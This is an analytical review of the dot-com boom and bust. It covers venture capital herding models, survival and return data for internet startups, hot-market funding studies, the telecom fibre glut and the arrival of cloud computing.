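The 40 richest firms were more likely to survive, but most of them had started early, and their advantage is no longer statistically significant once Goldfarb and colleagues control for starting date and type of business. Venture-backed firms had a 23% lower yearly risk of closing, but this difference is not statistically significant either. The margin of error runs from about half the risk of other firms to nearly a fifth more. Only 113 of the firms had venture backing, so a moderate benefit could easily have gone undetected.

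A venture fund may close a business that supports its founder and three employees to recover the remaining cash, even if the founder considers the business a success. Such closures would lower the survival rate of venture-backed firms even if the money had helped them. The researchers therefore also looked at returns, using the 138 firms that had raised at least $3 million each as the likely followers of Get Big Fast. Together, these firms had raised $2.92 billion. Half had closed by 2004. Another 17 had been bought or had sold shares to the public, for an average of about $73 million each, and 52 were still private.

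The firms that had closed or paid out returned a combined −44.5% a year, even with generous estimates for undisclosed sale prices. If all 52 private firms had then found buyers at the same average price, the whole group's return would have risen to 11.1% a year, well below what venture investors expect for the risk. Half of these companies survived, about the same share as in the full sample, but their backers still did badly. Haigh and Kirsch include a summary by Kirsch and Goldfarb, who write that "good ideas were marketed to investors as big ideas".

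The surviving venture-backed firms did slightly better on website traffic. Roughly a fifth had a site among the 100,000 most visited, compared with 15% of the other survivors. That is a small lead, given that the venture-backed firms had spent many millions of dollars to win an audience.

### How a few large bets start the copying

Goldfarb and colleagues use a *belief cascade* to explain why so many professional investors funded heavy spending that did so little good. In their model, investors don't have to be foolish or dishonest for this to happen, because people in a belief cascade sensibly ignore what they know themselves after watching others choose.

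Venture capitalists in the model decide one after another. Each meets one business opportunity, which suits a large project, a small project or no project. A project of the right size earns a profit of 10 for every 1 invested, and a project of the wrong size loses everything. Safe bonds earn 3. Nobody can see an opportunity's true type, but each venture capitalist gets a private hint, which is right half the time and indicates each of the other two types a quarter of the time.

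One type also accounts for two thirds of all opportunities, but nobody knows which. At the start, everyone gives "large" a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each. The higher probability for "large" represents the climate of the late 1990s, when business magazines presented economists' theories about network effects without most of their qualifications. Each venture capitalist sees the size of earlier bets, but not the hints that led to them. Results take six rounds to arrive.

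Now suppose that the first few investors all bet large. Someone whose own hint says "small" has to weigh that hint against what the others did. The paper's formulas give these expected profits for such a person:

| Large bets seen so far | Profit expected from a large bet | Profit expected from a small bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
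| 5 | 3.8 | 3.6 |

The profits exclude losses on failed projects, which the venture capitalist's own investors bear. Each of the first five investors still bets small if their hint is "small". From the sixth investor on, everyone bets large whatever their hint. The first five bets are enough to cause this, although each is only weak evidence. A large bet shows only that the investor's hint was not "small", because with these numbers even an investor whose hint is "no project" prefers a large bet to bonds.

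Once people start copying each other, nobody learns anything from further bets, because people would have bet the same way whatever their own information. Fifty large bets in a row are therefore no better evidence than five, and one piece of real news can end the consensus.

The example shows only that a cascade can happen. If conditions favour small projects, the chance that the first five investors all bet large is only about 7% with these numbers. Copying starts sooner when the reward for successful large projects is higher, and the prize for owning a whole market looked enormous in 1999. But the researchers acknowledge that they chose the starting beliefs and the sequence of hints to resemble the history they wanted to explain.

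They do have good evidence for one requirement of the model, that results arrive late. After Christmas 1998 the press judged online shops by their sales and customer numbers. *Fortune* took $2.3 billion of online sales as proof that companies were making money, when they were mostly losing it. The press began to judge the shops by profit only after the following Christmas.

### Why the money stopped instead of moving

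In round 7 of the example, venture capitalists learn that the first large project has failed, which breaks the cascade. More failures follow, the next three investors act on hints favoring small bets, and by round 10 everyone is copying small bets. If left alone, the industry would now correct its mistake.

But the funds' investors hear the results one round later, cannot tell large projects from small ones, and know that their managers bear none of the losses. By round 11 they have seen four projects fail, and they withdraw. The small projects already under way are good, but nobody outside the venture firms knows that yet. The first of them succeeds publicly in round 14, and the investors start funding the firms again.

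This explanation of why funding collapsed for good and bad ideas alike is attractive, but one of its predictions fits the record poorly. If venture capitalists had recognised the failure of Get Big Fast before stock market investors did, the average deal should have started to shrink before share prices fell. In Goldfarb and colleagues' data, internet deals grew to almost four times their early 1996 size by the summer of 2000, some months after the Nasdaq peaked. Either venture capitalists learned no sooner than stock market investors, or they learned sooner and kept making large investments, perhaps because they had already promised the money.

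### The case that too few firms entered

The *too-little-entry hypothesis* is about the number of internet companies, so it can be true even if investors put far too much money into them. Goldfarb and colleagues suggest that investors should have spread the same amount of money, or less, across more firms. Two obstacles kept those additional firms from entering.

During the boom, founders were deterred by the belief that the first company to get big would win the whole market. On that view, it made no sense to open the second online pet shop, let alone the fifth. One venture capitalist told *Business Week* in November 1999 that the leader in a market was great and the runner-up pretty good, but "number three is why bother". A founder who agreed would stay in a salaried job, even where a modest shop could have provided a living. Large investments also drove up the wages of programmers and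 other scarce staff, which made small projects harder to run at a profit. After the crash, founders no longer believed that only the first big company could succeed, but funding was no longer available.

The researchers' favourite example is Webvan, which built giant warehouses when a dozen small grocers might instead have tried different methods in different cities. strategy+business contrasts it with FreshDirect, which served 250,000 customers around New York from one building in Queens and became profitable in about 2006. Another late starter, the electronics seller Newegg, opened in 2001 and had sales of $1.3 billion four years later. These cases show that patient latecomers could succeed, but they are hand-picked successes, and Newegg started in the year when money was supposed to be unavailable.

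The statistical evidence that too few firms entered is weak. If too few entered, those that did should have survived unusually often, and Goldfarb and colleagues admit that the survival rate is their only direct evidence for the hypothesis. But the dot-coms' exit rate was ordinary, close to that of early carmakers. This counts against the idea that the boom drew in large numbers of hopeless companies, which would have closed faster, but it does little to show that thousands of viable ones were missing. The number of internet firms receiving venture capital also rose from about 50 a quarter in early 1998 to 490 in the first quarter of 2000, which would be surprising if too few firms were entering. Settling the question would require finding people who considered starting a company but decided against it because a large rival had got there first, and such people leave few records.

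### Other explanations for the same facts

Goldfarb and colleagues also consider the possibility that Get Big Fast was the right strategy but gave poor returns, because internet companies needed to be large to survive and earned too little to recover what they had spent on growing. In that case, the best-funded firms should have survived much more often than the rest, and newcomers should have stayed away afterwards. The 67% survival rate of the richest 40 firms gives this idea some support. It may be correct for a few markets, such as general retailing, where Amazon's size eventually paid off. It fails as an account of all 788 firms, because those with no outside money survived about as often as those with several million dollars.

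Wang instead attributes the dot-com failures mainly to competition from established companies. Dot-coms entered first because a website costs less than a chain of shops. Established retailers and banks adopted the Web more slowly, but could then combine it with their shops, brands and customers. As more of them succeeded, prices fell until online-only companies could no longer cover their costs. Online-only sellers' share of American online retail sales fell from 50% in 1999 to 25% in 2003, while online shopping kept growing through the crash. Wang compares this with FM radio, where owners of existing AM stations held more than 90% of FM stations by the early 1950s.

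If Wang is right, most of the extra entrants would have failed too. The argument is convincing for shops and banks, and it explains who took the customers, which the copying model does not. But it applies to only some markets. Only 18% of the firms in the Business Plan Archive sample planned to earn money by reselling goods. Google and Facebook grew in search and social networking, where no long-established company had goodwill to bring online.

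### What should have happened next

Goldfarb and colleagues could not test one prediction of the hypothesis in 2006. Once investors regained confidence, a new wave of venture-backed firms should have entered the markets that dot-coms had opened, on a smaller scale, and their competition should have hurt the survivors. No such wave would be expected if internet companies simply had to be big. The early signs were mixed. Ten venture-backed internet companies went public in the last quarter of 2004, the most in over four years, but commitments to internet venture funds had shown no upturn by the end of 2003, when the data ended.

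Twenty years later, the prediction looks about half right. New firms did begin to enter again, and they started small. Facebook's first outside investment, for example, was $500,000. None of the twelve dominant firms dates from the years when money was scarcest, which also fits the prediction. But the newcomers that became dominant mostly opened new markets, such as lodging in private homes and rides ordered by phone, instead of returning to groceries and pet food with a leaner plan. Investors also didn't give up Get Big Fast for good. They kept funding Uber as it lost billions of dollars on its way to a leading share of its market.

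## What venture capital records show about booms and busts

Goldfarb and colleagues report that investors committed $15.1 billion to venture funds for internet companies in the last quarter of 1999 and $283 million in the third quarter of 2001, a fall of 98%. By then, quarterly internet IPOs had fallen from 44 to none. They also found that the number of internet companies receiving venture money rose about tenfold from its early 1998 level, then returned to that level by the spring of 2002. The number of biotechnology and non-technology companies with venture funding held steady or grew slightly over the same years.

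In the two quarters after the Nasdaq's peak, venture firms still raised $16.5 billion, and 27 of their internet companies went public. Venture funds had also just paid their investors more than $20 billion in the first quarter of 2000, over five times as much as two quarters earlier, according to figures that Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2021) cite in *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing*.

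Swings in the stock market affect what venture firms buy, because an IPO is usually the best way to sell the shares a fund owns. This happens even though a fund usually lasts ten years and its shares do not trade, which should in principle protect it well. Janeway and colleagues list booms in electronics in the 1960s and in personal computers and biotechnology in the 1980s, all before the dot-com boom, and later ones in clean energy and blockchain. Because booms recur, researchers can compare startups that raised money in busy times with those that raised it in quiet times, without relying on the dot-com years alone.

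### Startups funded in hot markets

A *hot market* is a period in which unusually many startups receive funding. *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) is the most thorough study of how startups funded in hot markets turn out. It covers 12,285 American startups that received their first early-stage venture money between 1985 and 2004, and follows them to the end of 2010. By then 27% had gone bankrupt and 11% had held an IPO. The share that failed rises to 55% if it also includes private companies that had raised nothing for more than five years.

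Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf sorted the 80 quarters by the number of startups that received their first funding. They sorted 1985–90, 1991–97 and 1998–2004 separately so that the growth of the venture industry would not make every late quarter look busy.

| | Busy quarters | Quiet quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Startups first funded per quarter | 213 | 95 |
| Average first investment | $5.9m | $4.3m |
| Went bankrupt | 32% | 18% |
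| Held an IPO | 10% | 13% |
| Average value at IPO | $376m | $200m |
| Patents filed within three years of first funding | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent within three years | 8.4 | 5.5 |

The last three rows cover only the companies that went public, and the values leave out the new money each company raised in its IPO.

These averages could mislead, because startups funded in busy quarters may belong to different industries or go public in better years. The study therefore adjusts for industry, location, the startup's age and the amount it raised. After these adjustments, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of funding activity raised the chance of bankruptcy from 20% to 35%. Among startups that went public, the same move added about $54 million to a company's value, roughly a sixth of the average. The valuation estimate also adjusts for the year of listing, the company's revenue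 and the level of the Nasdaq.

The dot-com boom accounts for a good part of the extra failures. Without the startups first funded in 1998–2000, the link between funding activity and bankruptcy is less than half as strong, though it does not disappear. The link between funding activity and value at IPO hardly changes. Hot markets in general seem to produce more failures and more valuable successes, and the dot-com boom produced an unusually large number of failures.

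### Riskier or merely worse?

Among startups that succeeded, those funded during booms were more valuable than those funded in quiet times. This suggests that investors took bigger risks during booms, since riskier startups fail more often but tend to be worth more when they succeed. The usual explanation for the failures is that investors with too much money lower their standards, but that alone should have made the successful startups less valuable too.

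Investors may also be better at judging how risky a startup is than at judging whether it is good. The venture firm Bessemer turned down Intel, Apple, FedEx, eBay, PayPal and Google. Venture firms can tolerate a higher failure rate among the startups they do back if the few successes are large enough, because about a tenth of investments typically produce most of a fund's profit.

Another possible explanation is that different people invest in hot markets. Skilled investors might find the best startups while newcomers back the worst, which would produce more failures and bigger successes without anyone taking more risk. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf tested this by comparing each investor's choices in busy quarters with the same investor's choices in quiet ones. The link between busy quarters and failure was almost unchanged, and the link with value at IPO shrank by about 25%, so the mix of investors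 explains only part of the pattern.

The value of the successes depended heavily on the investors' experience. Among investors who had made at least five investments in the previous two years, startups backed in hot markets failed more often but were worth more if they went public. Less experienced investors had the same increase in failures, and their successes were not reliably worth more, so the startups they backed in hot markets may have been worse overall.

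The patent results help address a different objection. The study divides startups into only seven industries, with all software and internet companies in one group, so a fashionable niche within that group could attract venture money and fetch a high price at IPO even if its companies were nothing special. Patents depend much less on stock market fashion. After adjustments, a 10% rise in funding activity was associated with about 2% more patents per company and about 1.5% more citations per patent, which suggests that the successful companies from hot markets were also more inventive.

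Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf matched patents only to companies that went public, so nobody can tell from their data whether the startups that failed were also inventive. An investor who backed a few brilliant startups and many mediocre ones would look much the same in these data as one who backed many bold experiments.

The study also does not establish whether investments made in hot markets were better or worse on average. Startups funded in those markets were worth about a sixth more at IPO, but the share that reached an IPO was about a quarter lower, and each startup cost more to fund. By that rough estimate, the larger successes may not have made up for the extra failures. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf suspect that only the most experienced investors made money from their bolder choices. Writing soon after the crash, Gompers and Lerner argued that too much money in one sector can sharply reduce how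 much innovation venture funds produce. Both views can be right, since some companies funded in a boom can be unusually inventive even if most of the money is wasted.

### Separating money from opportunity

Venture firms invest heavily when a new technology appears, and companies built on new technology are risky. The pattern could therefore arise even if the abundance of money didn't affect investors' choices. To test whether abundant money changes what investors fund, researchers need a source of money unrelated to new technology.

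Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used the flow of money into buyout funds. These funds buy established companies, often old manufacturers, largely with borrowed money, and have little interest in new technology. But pension funds and university endowments often decide how much to put into "private equity" as a whole, which includes both buyout and venture funds. When they increase that amount, venture firms receive more money even if startups have become no more promising.

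The amount that buyout funds raise therefore helps predict how many startups venture firms will back five to eight quarters later, but it should have no connection with how risky those startups' ideas are. The study looks only at the changes in venture activity that buyout fundraising predicts, so it can estimate what happens when more money arrives for reasons unrelated to opportunity.

The effect on failure was about as large as before, and the effect on value at IPO roughly doubled. More money also led the same investors to back younger startups and to share the risk with fewer partners. The pattern therefore does not seem to come only from investors following risky new technologies.

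This conclusion assumes that buyout fundraising affects startups only through the supply of venture money. Low interest rates and rising share prices help buyout funds raise money, and they might also encourage founders to try bolder ideas. The delay of more than a year makes this less likely, and the results held after an adjustment for how much buyout funds were raising at the time of each investment. But twenty years contain only a few cycles, so the estimate is less certain than the sample of 12,285 startups suggests.

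### When the next round does not come

Venture firms usually fund a startup one stage at a time, looking at the results of each stage before deciding whether to fund the next. This limits how much they lose on ideas that do not work, but it leaves the startup dependent on investors' willingness to fund it a year or two later. *Financing risk* is the danger that a startup will fail to raise its next round even though its own prospects have not changed.

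*Financing Risk and Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2017) uses a mathematical model to show why this danger hurts the most novel companies more than others. Suppose two startups each need $5 million now and another $5 million later. One is a long shot with a large payoff, and the other is fairly safe. Each is worth nothing if its first stage fails or if the second payment never comes.

| | Long shot | Safer startup |
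|---|---|---|
| Chance that the first stage succeeds | 50% | 90% |
| Value after both stages | $18m | $12m |
| Expected profit if the second round is certain | $1.5m | $1.3m |
| Expected profit if the second round has a 50% chance of being available | −$1.75m | −$1.85m |
| Expected profit if the investor pays all $10m at the start | −$1m | $0.8m |

The long shot is the better investment if later funding is certain, but neither startup is worth backing in stages if it is doubtful. An investor can protect the safer startup by paying the full $10 million at the start, with little chance of regretting it. Doing the same for the long shot means losing the second $5 million half the time, which makes it a bad investment. In a cold market, the safer startup therefore still gets its money and the long shot does not, even though neither idea has changed.

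In the model, investors together always have enough money to fund every worthwhile project. Some funding rounds still don't happen because no single investor can support a company to the end, so each has to guess what the others will do. If investors expect others to stop funding a company, it makes sense for them to stop too, and the expectation comes true. This differs from the copying model in Goldfarb and colleagues' study, where investors follow others because they think the others know something about the business.

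Venture capitalists behave as if they worry about this. In October 2008 Douglas Leone, a partner at Sequoia Capital, warned a colleague that companies with less than a year's cash were in trouble.

*Propagation of Financial Shocks* (Townsend, 2015) found direct evidence that good companies can lose funding because of other companies' troubles. It examined companies outside information technology whose investors also owned shares in internet companies. In theory, the bust could have helped these companies, because a fund that gives up on its internet companies has more money left for the rest, or hurt them, if heavy losses left their investors short of money or unable to raise another fund.

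After the dot-com bust, the chance of raising another round fell significantly more for non-internet startups whose venture investors had backed internet companies than for similar startups whose investors had not. To test whether investors who backed internet companies had also chosen weaker startups in other fields, Townsend compared investors within the same startup. Those with more money in the internet were less likely to take part in its later rounds. The startup's quality cannot explain this difference, since the investors were all judging the same company.

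Missing funding rounds also affect how much innovation takes place. In *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?*, Howell, Lerner and colleagues (2020) studied four decades of American patents and found that those from venture-backed companies were better than average. They also found that innovation by these companies rose and fell with the economy more than innovation in general. Gompers and Lerner accepted that a long downturn could leave good companies without money, but thought many of the gloomier predictions at the time were exaggerated.

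### What investors earned

The crash did not wipe out all the gains on dot-com venture investments. Hendershott (2004), whose results Goldfarb and colleagues summarise, estimated the returns on more than 435 venture-backed dot-coms. A dollar invested in them between 1995 and 2000 was worth about $1.80 at the end of 2001, after most of the fall in share prices.

Almost all of this gain came from a handful of companies funded in 1995–97. Investors who arrived later, or who missed those few companies, did much worse. Hendershott thinks the early investors did well because they found the most profitable opportunities before anyone else, not because their companies were first in their markets. Timing may also have helped, because a company that raised money in 1996 had three or four years to go public before the IPO market closed, while one that raised it in late 1999 had a few months.

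How well the venture investments of 1998–2000 appear to have performed depends heavily on the end date. Neither Google nor Netflix had gone public by the end of 2001, and Sequoia's stake in Google alone would later be worth $4 billion, more than a quarter of what investors had committed to internet venture funds in the last quarter of 1999. The investments would look better if valued ten years later, but only for the few funds that owned companies that succeeded.

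### Are great firms founded in recessions?

After a crash, people often point out that many great companies began in bad times. Much of the evidence comes from *The Economic Future Just Happened* (Stangler, 2009), a study for the Kauffman Foundation, which supports entrepreneurship. Stangler found out when 488 of the companies on *Fortune* magazine's 2009 list of the 500 largest in America were founded. Of these, 256 (52%) had started in a recession or a bear market, which is a fall of 20% or more in share prices. Leaving out companies older than the official recession records raises the share to 57%.

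*Recessions and Entrepreneurship*, in the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond's magazine *Econ Focus*, soon repeated the claim. Stangler (2020) repeated it when the pandemic began and added that later updates had given similar results.

The 57% figure looks impressive compared with how common recessions and bear markets are. Stangler calculates that the American economy was in recession for 31% of the months from 1855 to 2002, and in a recession or a bear market for 43% of the time since 1945.

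The comparison is unfair, however, because it compares years with months. Founding dates usually give only a year, so even a short recession makes the whole year count as a recession year. The 2001 recession lasted eight months, for example, but Stangler counts every company founded in 2001 as a recession company. By the dates in *Business Cycle Expansions and Contractions*, 74 of the 148 calendar years from 1855 to 2002 included at least one month of recession. If companies started at random times, about half would fall in a recession year. The actual share was 203 out of 448, or 45%. Including bear markets adds another 53 companies, but it also adds more years.

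Half is only an approximate benchmark. Recession years were about twice as common before 1946 as after, so an exact benchmark would depend on how many businesses started in each period. Still, the count is not good evidence that recessions produce more than their share of large companies. Stangler was more careful than many who quoted the study, calling the data far from conclusive and acknowledging survivorship bias. Stangler also reported that 48% to 49% of new American firms survive to age five, with very little difference between those started in good years and bad ones.

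Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf see no conflict between the claim and their results. In their data, startups that first raised money in cold markets went bankrupt less often and went public more often, but were less likely to become extreme successes. Cold venture markets don't always coincide with recessions, though. The 2001 recession ended that November, but internet venture funding was still depressed two years later.

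Studies of ordinary companies mostly find the opposite. Sedláček and Sterk (2017), in *The Growth Potential of Startups over the Business Cycle*, followed American firms grouped by the year they started. Groups that started in bad years employed fewer people for years afterwards, mainly because the firms were smaller, not because there were fewer of them. In their model, most of the difference comes from conditions at the start, because a smaller share of startups in bad years have the potential to grow large.

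Moreira's *Firm Dynamics, Persistent Effects of Entry Conditions, and Business Cycles* reports a similar result, using records of all American businesses since the late 1970s. Businesses that start in downturns begin smaller and show no sign of catching up even after many years. This is partly because demand is weak and partly because different people decide to start businesses in downturns. The pattern may not hold everywhere, since Italian firms that start in recessions tend to be larger than others and to stay larger.

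The best evidence that starting in a recession can help a firm comes from innovative startups. Bias and Ljungqvist, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Do start-ups formed during recessions fare better?* (2023), studied startups with patent applications around the recession of 2008–09. Because the timing of patent decisions is partly luck, they could compare similar startups that began in good times and bad. Those that began in the recession survived more often, increased sales and employment faster, and were later more inventive. Funding did not explain the difference. The recession startups found it easier to keep their founding inventors and build research teams around them, presumably because fewer other jobs were available.

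These findings are compatible because they measure different things. The studies of all firms include the effect of bad times on who starts a business and how ambitious it is. Bias and Ljungqvist try to remove that effect and estimate how the same kind of startup would have done at a different time. A crash can therefore reduce the number of ambitious startups and still improve the chances of those that start anyway, provided they can pay their inventors until investors return.

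## Fibre, computing and internet use after the crash

Besides money and people, an internet startup needs network capacity and computers, and many writers believe that the bust made both cheap. They argue that investors in the networks of the 1990s lost their money, but the cables stayed in the ground and later firms used them at a fraction of the original cost. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, offers Newsweek's readers some comfort during the AI sell-off by saying that demand caught up and the networks were eventually used, even though many of their builders failed. Croucher relies on O'Trakoun's *Seeing Double* (2025), a short article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond that gives no figures for that point.

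The argument holds only if the firms that later dominated used this capacity and paid less for it than they would have without the bust.

### The telecom boom

The boom that Couper and colleagues describe followed the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which opened US local telephone service to more competition while fibre optics and digital mobile networks were improving quickly. Odlyzko (2008), in *Technology manias*, estimates that physical investment in the boom was about $150 billion, or 1.5% of a year's US output, compared with $10 billion to $20 billion for the dot-coms.

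Some companies built fibre networks along the same routes. A consultant in Washington told Gerena, who was writing for the Richmond Fed, that each firm was laying fibre next to what another had laid the month before. The mayor eventually imposed a moratorium on digging trenches.

O'Trakoun compares the early part of the telecom boom with the AI boom. Investment in communications equipment rose 37% after inflation between the start of 1995 and the third quarter of 1997. Investment in information processing equipment and software rose 23% between late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and the middle of 2025. Spending on construction of communications buildings and lines hardly grew until 1999, while spending on construction of data centres almost tripled in two and a half years. The equipment comparison is rough, because the recent category includes nearly all business computers and software, most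 of them unrelated to AI. It also stops in 1997, when the telecom boom had barely begun.

### The myth of traffic doubling every 100 days

Executives, regulators and journalists justified building fibre networks by repeating the claim that internet traffic doubled every three months, or every 100 days. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator, wrote that traffic was doubling at this rate in 1999. In late 2000 the head of Level 3, a network builder, cited a similar rate as proof that the supply of fibre could not meet demand within the next few years.

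In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T's research laboratories, found that traffic was growing by about 100% a year, with a margin of error from 70% to 150%. It had doubled every three months only in 1995 and 1996. He also pointed out that simple arithmetic was enough to reject the claim that this pace had continued. Traffic that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year and about 17-million-fold in six years. The main long-distance links of the American internet carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. Had their traffic kept doubling every three months, they would have carried about 240 million terabytes a month six years later, enough to send 500 million people a decent video stream around the clock. Most of those people had modems about fifty times too slow for that, and used them for less than an hour a day. The links actually carried between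 20,000 and 35,000 terabytes in December 2000.

A shortage of capacity wasn't holding traffic back either. On the transatlantic link of SWITCH, the Swiss university network, traffic grew at a steady 88% a year from 1996 to early 2001. By late 1998 the link was badly congested, and SWITCH tripled its capacity. Traffic grew faster for a short time, then returned to its usual growth rate.

The network builders also mistakenly applied the internet's growth rate to everything their cables carried. At the end of 1997, the internet used about a tenth of the bandwidth on American long-distance networks. Telephone calls and the private data lines that companies leased used the rest, and both grew much more slowly.

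| Use of US long-distance networks | Share of bandwidth, end of 1997 | Growth per year | Size after four years (1997 total = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone calls | 45% | 10% | 66 |
| Private data lines | 45% | 40% | 173 |
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
| Total | 100% | | 399 |

Demand therefore roughly quadrupled by the end of 2001. Over the same four years, the length of long-distance fibre in the ground grew fivefold. New equipment that sends many colours of light down one strand raised the capacity of each strand about a hundredfold. Together, these changes meant the network could carry about 500 times as much traffic as before.

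In 2002 the research firm TeleGeography estimated that only 2.7% of the fibre installed in the United States was in use. Engineers call the rest *dark fibre*, because no light passes through it. By then the price of bandwidth had fallen by an average of 65% a year for two years, to about an eighth of its starting level. Most of the American long-haul carriers filed for bankruptcy protection. Noam dates the industry's partial recovery from 2004.

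Global Crossing failed even though it had forecast traffic growth fairly accurately. In *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, a discussion among network engineers, Odlyzko recalls learning from the lawsuits after the crash that the company had planned for traffic to double every year, which is about what happened. It had also assumed that rivals would struggle to obtain undersea fibre, cable-laying ships and permits, but competitors who believed in much faster growth soon built their own cables.

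### What kept growing

Internet use grew throughout the fall in share prices. The retail figures below come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *E-Commerce Retail Sales* (2026), and the broadband figures come from the FCC's *High-Speed Services for Internet Access* (2006). The FCC counts any line faster than 200 kilobits per second in at least one direction, which is several times the speed of a dial-up modem.

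| Year | US online retail sales ($bn) | Change on the year | US home broadband lines in December (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 5.2 (last quarter only) | – | 1.8 |
| 2000 | 27.2 | – | 5.2 |
| 2001 | 33.5 | 23% | 11.0 |
| 2002 | 43.5 | 30% | 17.4 |
| 2003 | 55.7 | 28% | 26.0 |
| 2004 | 70.3 | 26% | 35.3 |
| 2005 | 88.8 | 26% | 42.9 |

The crash and the recession of 2001 slowed the growth of online shopping, though most of the effect doesn't show in the yearly totals. Year-on-year sales growth fell from 70% in the last quarter of 2000 to 11% in the third quarter of 2001, and was back above 30% a year later. Online sales were still a small part of retailing, rising from 0.6% of all American retail sales at the end of 1999 to 1.5% at the end of 2002, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* (2026).

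Home broadband grew almost tenfold between the end of 1999 and the end of 2002, with no visible pause. The number of people online grew more slowly, because many households that bought broadband already had dial-up. Worldwide, roughly 400 million people used the internet in 2000 and about a billion in 2005.

Internet use had grown, so internet companies had a much larger market in 2003 than in 1999. But this growth is not evidence that the crash helped, since use was already increasing while stock prices were rising.

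### From the glut to the firms

Most of the surplus fibre ran between cities, and a household could not use it without a fast connection of its own. Most of these connections used older wires. At the end of 2005, 57.5% of American home broadband lines used the cable television network, 40.5% used telephone lines, and only 0.5% used fibre all the way to the home. Established local telephone companies or their affiliates provided 96% of the broadband lines that ran over telephone wires, so the new competitors of the boom years provided few of them. Cheap long-distance capacity must have lowered internet providers' costs, but somebody still had to pay to upgrade the lines to each street.

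The best evidence that a dominant firm used the surplus fibre concerns Google. In early 2005 Google was advertising for someone to work on fibre, and a reader of the technology forum Slashdot wondered in *Google's Dark Fibre Plans?* (2005) whether it meant to become an internet provider. Data Center Knowledge's *Google* (2006) reports that Google's Chris Sacca later confirmed that the company had bought a lot of dark fibre. He said Google needed it to connect its data centres to one another and to AT&T's network.

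The price Google paid is less certain. WNYC Studios' *A Superhighway of One's Own* reports that it paid "pennies on the dollar", but the programme relies on the journalist Om Malik's contacts and gives no contract or sum. A low price is easy to believe, since bandwidth prices had fallen. The glut saved Google money, perhaps a lot, but Google was already profitable, publicly traded and the leader in its market when it made these purchases, and it would have dominated search anyway.

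Google also used fibre unrelated to the boom. The surplus fibre of the 1990s did not reach The Dalles, a small town in Oregon. The town built its own network for $1.8 million because the telephone company Sprint was in no hurry to provide the service it wanted. Government grants paid half and a loan paid the rest. Google then put its best-known data centre there, according to Community Networks' *How a Muni Network in The Dalles Led to a $600 million*.

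YouTube, which opened in 2005, must have benefited from the fall in bandwidth prices, because it was free and video uses far more bandwidth than text, but this is an inference. It also needed viewers with fast connections. The United States had 35 million home broadband lines at the end of 2004, nearly seven times as many as in 2000, and almost all of them ran over telephone or television wires.

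Prices would also have fallen without the glut. The hundredfold improvement in equipment was enough to cover the fourfold growth in demand to 2001, even if nobody had laid any more fibre after 1997. If each kind of traffic had kept growing at the rates in the table above, total demand would not have reached 100 times its 1997 level until about 2007, and 500 times until about 2010. This calculation overstates the capacity of the old cables, some of which could not carry the newest signals or went to the wrong places. It still suggests that later firms owed much of their cheap bandwidth to better lasers and receivers, and would have had it without the bankruptcies, though perhaps a few years later.

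New owners bought some failed companies' assets cheaply. Iridium spent around $6 billion on satellites for mobile telephones before going bankrupt in August 1999, and private investors later bought it for $25 million, according to the Australian website Caslon. Its rivals Globalstar, ICO and Orbcomm also went bankrupt. However, Iridium failed while the Nasdaq was still rising, and none of the twelve dominant internet firms grew out of these networks.

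Odlyzko regarded about $100 billion of long-haul fibre as a waste, except that it helped somewhat to force the industry to restructure. This doesn't necessarily contradict O'Trakoun, because demand did grow, but new cables met a good part of it. In the engineers' discussion, Odlyzko's impression is that carriers never lit much of the fibre from around 2000, because better fibre came on the market. Communications of the ACM also describes miles of boom-era cable that nobody ever connected, while companies laid new fibre.

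In that discussion, Odlyzko asks for solid data, even from a single large carrier, but none of the engineers who reply can supply any. How much of the glut was eventually used remains disputed.

Odlyzko was much more positive about the dot-coms themselves, which in 2008 he considered a great success for society because Yahoo alone was worth more than all the failures had cost. Yahoo later lost most of its value, but Google and Amazon are stronger examples of the same point. The dot-coms therefore lost the least in total and left the most value behind, in a few surviving companies.

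### Free software and rented computers

Computing also became cheaper for startups, though this had little to do with companies going bankrupt. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen recalls that an internet company in the 1990s had to buy Sun servers, Cisco networking equipment, Oracle databases and EMC storage before it could launch. Newer startups could use *open-source* software, which anyone may copy and change without paying for a licence, and from 2006 they could also rent computers instead of buying them.

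Amazon launched its storage service that spring and its computing service in the autumn, as Amazon Web Services (AWS). A startup could now rent a small amount of computing and add more as customers arrived, an arrangement known as *cloud computing*. Previously, it had to buy enough machines in advance to handle the demand it would face if it succeeded, even though it probably wouldn't.

Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, tested how cloud computing changed startup funding. They studied 8,961 American startups that received their first early-stage venture money between 2002 and 2010. Cloud computing mattered a lot to online shops, software companies and social networks, but hardly at all to companies developing drugs or semiconductors. They therefore divided 26 industries into eight that stood to benefit and the rest, and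 compared how each group changed after 2005. General changes in the venture market should have affected both groups, so a difference between them is more likely to come from the cloud.

| After the launch of AWS, in industries that stood to benefit | |
|---|---|
| Size of the first investment, relative to other industries | 15–27% smaller |
| Startups first funded per year | From about 375 to more than 700 (other industries: 350 to 450) |
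| Chance of receiving a second investment | Lower |
| Chance of failure | Higher |
| Rise in value between the first and second investment | 15–20% larger |

The first investment was $670,000 to $1.3 million smaller on average, but by the third year after it, startups in the two groups had raised similar totals. Renting let founders postpone the big expenses until they knew whether anyone wanted the product, but it did not make a large internet company cheaper to run. Dropbox, which stores people's files, started in 2007 on Amazon's computers and moved to its own once it was large enough to save money that way.

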